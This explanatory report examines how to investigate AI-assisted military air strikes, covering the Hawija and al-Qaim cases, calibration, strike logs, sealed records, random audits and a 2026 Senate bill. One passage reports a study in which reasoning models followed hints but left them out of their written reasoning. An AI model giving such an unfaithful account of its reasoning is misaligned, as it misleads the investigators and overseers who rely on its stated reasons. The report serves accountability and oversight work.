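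Ground reporting also depends on who controls the area. Islamic State held Hawija until October 2017 and killed people it caught passing on information. A local informant told the commission that Islamic State had killed a relative after catching him making a phone call. The International Committee of the Red Cross had told Dutch diplomats in April 2015, before the attack, that its local network could help to find out what air strikes had done. Dutch diplomats met the organisation about this in September, but the commission could not establish whether the meeting led to anything. Ministers later told parliament that the contact had begun only in August.

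Comparing many records can reveal patterns, and the one form in 500 is the best example here. Nobody reading the Hawija form alone could have known whether leaving out a suspicion was one commander's choice or a general habit. The experts could tell because the ministry gave them every form. Outsiders can make similar comparisons with published figures. At a hearing in November 2017, Airwars ranked the Netherlands as the least open member of the coalition about civilian deaths. Dutch MPs had called that hearing less than two weeks after Khan and Gopal published their survey of strikes in Iraq. The survey did not identify the Dutch attack on Hawija, but it made MPs doubt the official numbers.

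Parliament had the most formal power but was also the easiest to mislead. Its members asked about civilian deaths from 2015 onwards and got wrong or incomplete answers. Evidence from outside the ministry helped them most. After NOS and NRC reported on the attack in October 2019, the minister sent parliament a ten-page explanation within three weeks. Esper refused to give the Dutch minister the investigation reports requested in January 2020, because the Netherlands lacked the "appropriate security clearances", but NOS and NRC used American law to obtain partly released versions that April.

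The commission could question soldiers and read secret files, which no journalist could do. But the ministry gave it a filtered archive of the mission and an edited video. The commission also found thirteen short clips in the defence archive in Rijswijk, but none was a full recording. Nobody told the commission, which was still at work, that defence staff had made the original recordings searchable in September 2024 and moved them to the same archive in November.

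## Which records and tests would reveal a hidden error?

On the night of 2 February 2024, a US air strike hit a parked car in al-Qaim, in western Iraq. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the student whose death the military later acknowledged, was standing a few metres away. His brother told Airwars that the family needed two days to gather the remains.

The official account of the deaths stayed vague. In late 2024 the military said it was "more likely than not" that the strike had killed two civilians, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, a repost of an Independent article. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* notes that the military's report did not specify whether the two had died in Iraq or in an incident in Syria the same day. By July 2025 the official count for the strike was one, an adult man. The condolence letter to the family mentioned al-Rawi by name but did not describe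 what had happened.

Officials also contradicted each other about the software's role.

| When | Who | Statement | What it suggests about this strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Schuyler Moore, US Central Command's chief technology officer | "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats" | Maven may have found the target |
| By March 2026, first reply | A Central Command spokesperson | An internal investigation gave "no indication that AI was used" | Maven played no part |
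| By March 2026, second reply | The same spokesperson | The military has "no way of knowing" whether Moore's description covered this strike | Nobody can tell |

All three statements could be sincere. Moore may not have been referring to every target hit that night. Harm assessments usually ignore how the force chose its target, and an inquiry that did so would find no indication of AI even if Maven had picked out the car.

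The missing record matters because al-Rawi's death has at least three possible explanations. The software may have marked a harmless car as a threat. It may have marked a real threat, and planners may then have failed to notice who was standing nearby. Or analysts may have chosen the car without any software. Engineers would need to fix the software in the first case, but retraining it would not help in the other two. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in desert like that of western Iraq, so a software error is plausible, but no evidence shows that one happened. Without the record, Palantir also cannot show that Maven was not at fault.

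A label identifying AI-generated intelligence might have settled the question. In 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. If that disclosure stayed on a target's file until after the strike, a spokesperson could check within minutes whether the file included AI-generated intelligence.

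### How software can obscure its own errors

Wrongful deaths that reviewers miss can spoil the software's training and make the software look accurate in tests. Suppose a force attacks 200 people picked by the software. Of these, 150 are fighters and 50 are drivers who didn't know their passengers were fighters. Reviewers recognise 5 of the mistakes and record the other 195 people as fighters.

A test against these files would score the software as right in 195 of 200 cases, or 97.5%, when it was actually right in 75%. It is not publicly known whether any armed force retrains or tests targeting software this way.

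Engineers could avoid this by using only cases where someone has established who the dead were. A related clause in the U.S. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), a defence bill for 2027, would update the Pentagon's data strategy to include standards that "treat the absence of a data assertion as unknown rather than false". An empty field for civilian deaths in a strike file would then mean that the number was unknown, and no program could treat it as zero.

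**Confidence scores** can also mislead. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right, so that about 90 of every 100 objects scored at 90% are what the software calls them. A model can be well calibrated for the places in its training data and badly calibrated elsewhere. ARI's example is a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do worse in Russia or Germany because the land looks different. If only 30 of 100 objects scored at 90% in a desert were correctly identified, the operator would still see "90%" on the screen.

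Hurried reviewers probably spend the least time on the targets with the highest scores, so mistakes there are the most likely to get through. An audit of only low-scoring targets would miss them. To check calibration, engineers have to group past predictions by score and compare each group with ground truth, separately for each kind of terrain.

Language models can explain a recommendation fluently while leaving out what actually produced it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions that came with hints about the answer. The models often changed their answer to match the hint, but usually did not mention the hint in their written reasoning. These were laboratory tests of general-purpose models, not of a weapon or a targeting program. But if a model proposes a house as a target, an investigator should not treat its written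 reasons as a record of why it did so.

### Logs that let investigators replay a strike

A useful log of an AI-assisted strike would contain:

- the inputs, such as images and database entries, with their dates
- the software version and its settings, including any score threshold
- the output, with its score
- what the operator saw and did, how long it took, and any warning the operator dismissed
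- the name of the person who approved the attack.

With older systems, investigators could often find the cause of an error by reading the rules in the software. The RAF inquiry into the loss of the Tornado did this when it identified Patriot's overly broad criteria. A machine-learning model has no list of rules, but engineers can rerun the case, changing one thing at a time. They can do this only if the force has kept the model version and inputs from the original case. If the label "rocket launcher" disappears when they blot out a pipe on the roof of a car in the image, the pipe was probably part of the cause.

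Logs also show hurried approvals, even if no one admits to them. If an officer approved 90 targets in half an hour, the timestamps will show an average of 20 seconds per target.

In the Minab case, a log of this kind would have shown who dismissed the warnings about old data, but not that the building was a school, because every entry would have repeated the military label from the database. Investigators still need evidence from outside the log to establish what a building actually is.

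A drone that destroys itself usually destroys its log too. The force can at least keep a copy of the software and mission settings it loaded before launch, which would show what the drone was allowed to attack.

The Pentagon may not be buying software that can produce such records. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took an imaginary AI project through the planning stage of the Pentagon's main route for buying software. They found weak or missing instructions on tracing models, managing training data, deciding when to retrain and watching for declining performance. Other Pentagon documents fill some of these gaps, but each programme office has to find those documents and decide how to apply them. The study assessed guidance, not real purchases, so some offices may do better than the documents require.

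### Sealing the records

A force that keeps its own logs can alter or delete them. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way for states to prove, without giving inspectors every record, that a person controlled each attack. The force would store its records and deposit only a digital fingerprint of them with an outside body.

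The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. If someone changes a single pixel of a video, the code changes completely, and nobody can practically reconstruct the video from the code. One version of the procedure would work like this:

1. After a strike, the system combines the log, the video and the code from the previous strike into one file.
2. It calculates a code for that file, and the force sends the code to the outside body within a fixed time.
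3. If someone later questions the strike, the force gives the file to an inspector with the right clearance.
4. The inspector recalculates the code and compares it with the deposited one.

Because each file contains the previous code, deleting strike 318 would leave strike 319 with a code that matches nothing.

A code deposited in June 2015 would have helped after the Dutch attack on Hawija, when the defence ministry wrongly said that its video of the damage no longer existed. The code would have given the commission a specific recording to demand and a way to check whether any video it received was the original or an edited copy. If the ministry had destroyed the recording, the code could not have recovered it, but the commission would have known that it was missing.

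Sealing cannot correct a report that was already false, or reveal a strike that nobody entered. Ammunition records can help auditors find unrecorded strikes. If a squadron draws 40 bombs, returns 12 and logs 26 strikes with one bomb each, auditors should ask what happened to the other two bombs.

### Learning from near misses

Investigators never see most of the mistakes people catch before a strike, but those mistakes can lead to the ones people missed. Suppose a program mistakes the same kind of water tank for a rocket launcher 30 times, across six units. Reviewers catch 28 of the mistakes, and each unit treats its four or five as a nuisance. In a shared database, the 28 reports would form an obvious pattern, which could lead staff to the two tanks the force bombed.

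Aviation has worked this way for decades. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator normally does not punish people for honest mistakes they report promptly.

Accidents in testing belong in such a database too. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) describes a US Navy test in which a drone was out of human control for three minutes and capsized a tugboat. The Coast Guard had to rescue the captain. A team working on a different drone with similar control software would want to know what went wrong.

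An incident database contains only what somebody noticed and was willing to report. It does little to reveal undetected errors that resemble no known near miss. People will also stop contributing if a report can end their career, so the rules have to protect those who report mistakes but not those who hide them.

### What independent testers can find

Testers can look for mistakes before anyone dies, and they know what each object really is because they set up the test. They can park real ambulances among military trucks, repeat the test in different weather, and try to fool the software as an enemy would. They can also measure calibration, which is how closely the software's stated confidence matches how often it is right. That is hard to do in a war because nobody returns to most of the targets to check what was there.

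Testers can check a language model's stated reason by removing it from the input. If the stated reason for recommending a house as a target is an intercepted phone call, they delete the call and run the model again. If the model still recommends the house, the call was not necessary to the recommendation. This does not prove that the call had no effect, since there may have been several sufficient reasons, but a reviewer who approved the target because of the call would want to know that the model recommends the house without it.

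ARI wants developers to write down known failure modes and suitable uses before the Pentagon signs a contract. An operator could then learn that a model does badly in snow before relying on it in winter. Testers independent of the developer should check this document, because a company has a reason to understate its product's weaknesses.

Testing is limited mainly because testers usually give the software accurate background information. If a wartime database lists a school as a barracks, software that passed every test can still recommend the school as a target. Tests should therefore include outdated and contradictory files to check whether the software or its operators detect the problems. The Pentagon's cuts to its operational testing office make such tests less likely.

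### Auditing strikes that nobody complained about

Complaints lead investigators to strikes that surviving witnesses were able to report. To find the others, auditors have to examine randomly chosen strikes whether or not anyone has complained, much as Khan and Gopal did in their sample area of Iraq.

The number of strikes they need depends on how rare errors are. The calculation is the same as for a weapon's test attacks: if 1% of strikes are wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen strikes include no wrong one is 0.99^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, this has to be 5% or less:

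0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

Auditors must therefore examine 299 strikes. The table gives the number for other error rates, and for auditors who recognise only some of the errors they examine.

| Share of strikes that are wrong | Auditors recognise every error | Auditors recognise half | Auditors recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |

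The last column is realistic for auditors who only rewatch the video, if they miss as much as the first reports from the air did in Larry Lewis's Afghan sample. At that rate, 299 thorough investigations on the ground provide as much evidence as nearly 3,000 video reviews.

Finding one error shows that errors happen, but not how often. If auditors found 3 errors in 299 strikes, their best estimate of the error rate would be 1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Comparing strikes that used software with strikes that did not requires a much larger sample. Auditors would need about 2,300 strikes of each kind to reliably distinguish a 2% error rate from a 1% rate. A force could make this comparison only after a large campaign, and only if its logs recorded which strikes used the software.

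Random audits also discourage concealment. If auditors examine 5% of strikes, an officer who hides one error will probably not be caught, but a unit that hides 20 has a 64% chance that auditors will examine at least one of them. Because auditors choose strikes without waiting for a referral, their list would avoid one of the main problems with the two-list estimate of missing cases.

The auditors must draw the sample themselves from a complete list of strikes. A commander who chose the 299 strikes could pick only strikes on isolated trenches. Sealed records would help because the outside body would already hold a code for every logged strike and could draw the sample from those codes.

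Auditors cannot visit some strike sites because the area is too dangerous or the government will not let them in. They can still phone relatives, compare satellite pictures and ask hospitals for records, though they will miss more than they would in person. They should report how many of the selected strikes they could not resolve. Replacing those with easier cases would make the force look better than it is.

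### The Senate's attempt to require records

In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would put several of these measures into law. The vote was 18 to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

The Arms Control Association explains in its summary that autonomous weapons would have to record target selection data and logic. The committee took much of its text from other bills, including Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which also lists "human operator actions" and requires enough detail for a review after the attack. It is unclear what a record of "decision logic" would be for a model without written rules. A sensible reading is that the record would include the exact model version and its inputs, so that engineers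 could replay the decision.

Unlike the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the committee's section on autonomous weapons and AI also covers software that helps validate a target or decide whether to attack it. But the section exempts "systems that are not weapon systems" from its main requirements, including the one to keep records. Lawyers could argue that this exempts a program like Maven from keeping them. They could also argue that the section doesn't apply at all to software that only finds "where there might be threats", as Moore put it, because such software works too early in the process.

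The exemption does not cover the bill's incident repository, a central database modelled on aviation safety reporting. Staff would have to report malfunctions, unexpected behaviour and cases where a system "selected or engaged targets inconsistent with commander intent", even if nobody fired. They would therefore have to report the water tanks that reviewers rejected. They might not have to report Minab, because the missiles hit the building that commanders meant to hit. The defence secretary could add other kinds of event, and should add any strike on a target that turns out to have been misidentified.

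Three other parts of the bill would help investigators:

- The operational testing office would have to make sure that covered systems work in realistic conditions, whichever purchasing route the Pentagon used.
- AI contractors would have to supply a list of their models, versions and training data, with a history of who changed what and why. They would have 48 hours to deliver an updated list on request.
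- Reviews after an attack would have to be able to identify the people responsible for the decision.

The contractor's list would show which versions exist, but an investigator would still need the strike's own log to know which one was running.

The bill also gives the Pentagon some room to avoid these duties. Nothing in its section on autonomous weapons and AI prevents "rapid development and deployment" in a crisis or war. A programme manager might read this as permission to field a system first and add the logging later, even though the records are most needed in war.

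On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a compromise between its own bill and the one the House passed in July. The House bill had taken a different approach, ordering updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons. The compromise's research and testing title has a section on the availability of the operational testing office's annual reports and another on a "test and evaluation repository". A repository of test data would be useful, but it would not replace a database of combat incidents.

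The committee, which had a Republican majority, accepted the clauses on records and incidents from Democratic senators. The clauses will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the version of the bill that Congress passes and the president signs.

### Secrecy, cost and enemy access

Armed forces have good reasons to keep targeting records secret. A log can reveal an informant, a tapped phone or the quality of a satellite's camera. But they can still show the records to some investigators without making them public. The Sorgdrager commission read classified files and published its conclusions but not the files. Sealed records make this easier, because the outside body holds only codes until there is a reason to open a file. An enemy could still infer from the number of codes how many strikes a force is carrying out, so the force could send a single code for each day's strikes.

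The audits and record storage would cost little by military standards. If two investigators spent five working days on each strike, 299 audits would take 2,990 days of work, or about 14 people for a year. The Pentagon's civilian-protection programme had just under 200 people before the cuts. Storage would cost even less. At 20 gigabytes a strike, 1,000 strikes a day for 100 days would produce 2,000 terabytes. Ordinary commercial storage costs around $20 a terabyte each month, or $40,000 a month in total. A secure military system could cost ten times as much and still not be a serious expense. Travel and protection for investigators would probably cost more than either their labour or the storage.

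The most serious objection is that an enemy might get hold of the records. Engineers can reduce the risk from captured drones by having each drone encrypt its log with a key that can't decrypt it, and keeping the decryption key at headquarters. The Russian drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia illustrates the risk, because its object-recognition software was unencrypted.

An incident repository is a more attractive target, because it lists the situations that confuse a weapon. An enemy who read that a drone ignores vehicles under a certain kind of netting could hide its own vehicles that way. The force could reduce this risk, though not remove it, by storing technical details separately, restricting who can search them and fixing the worst faults before sharing them widely. But an enemy can also discover the weakness by watching the weapon fail, and without the repository, the force's other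 units might learn of it only after the enemy does.
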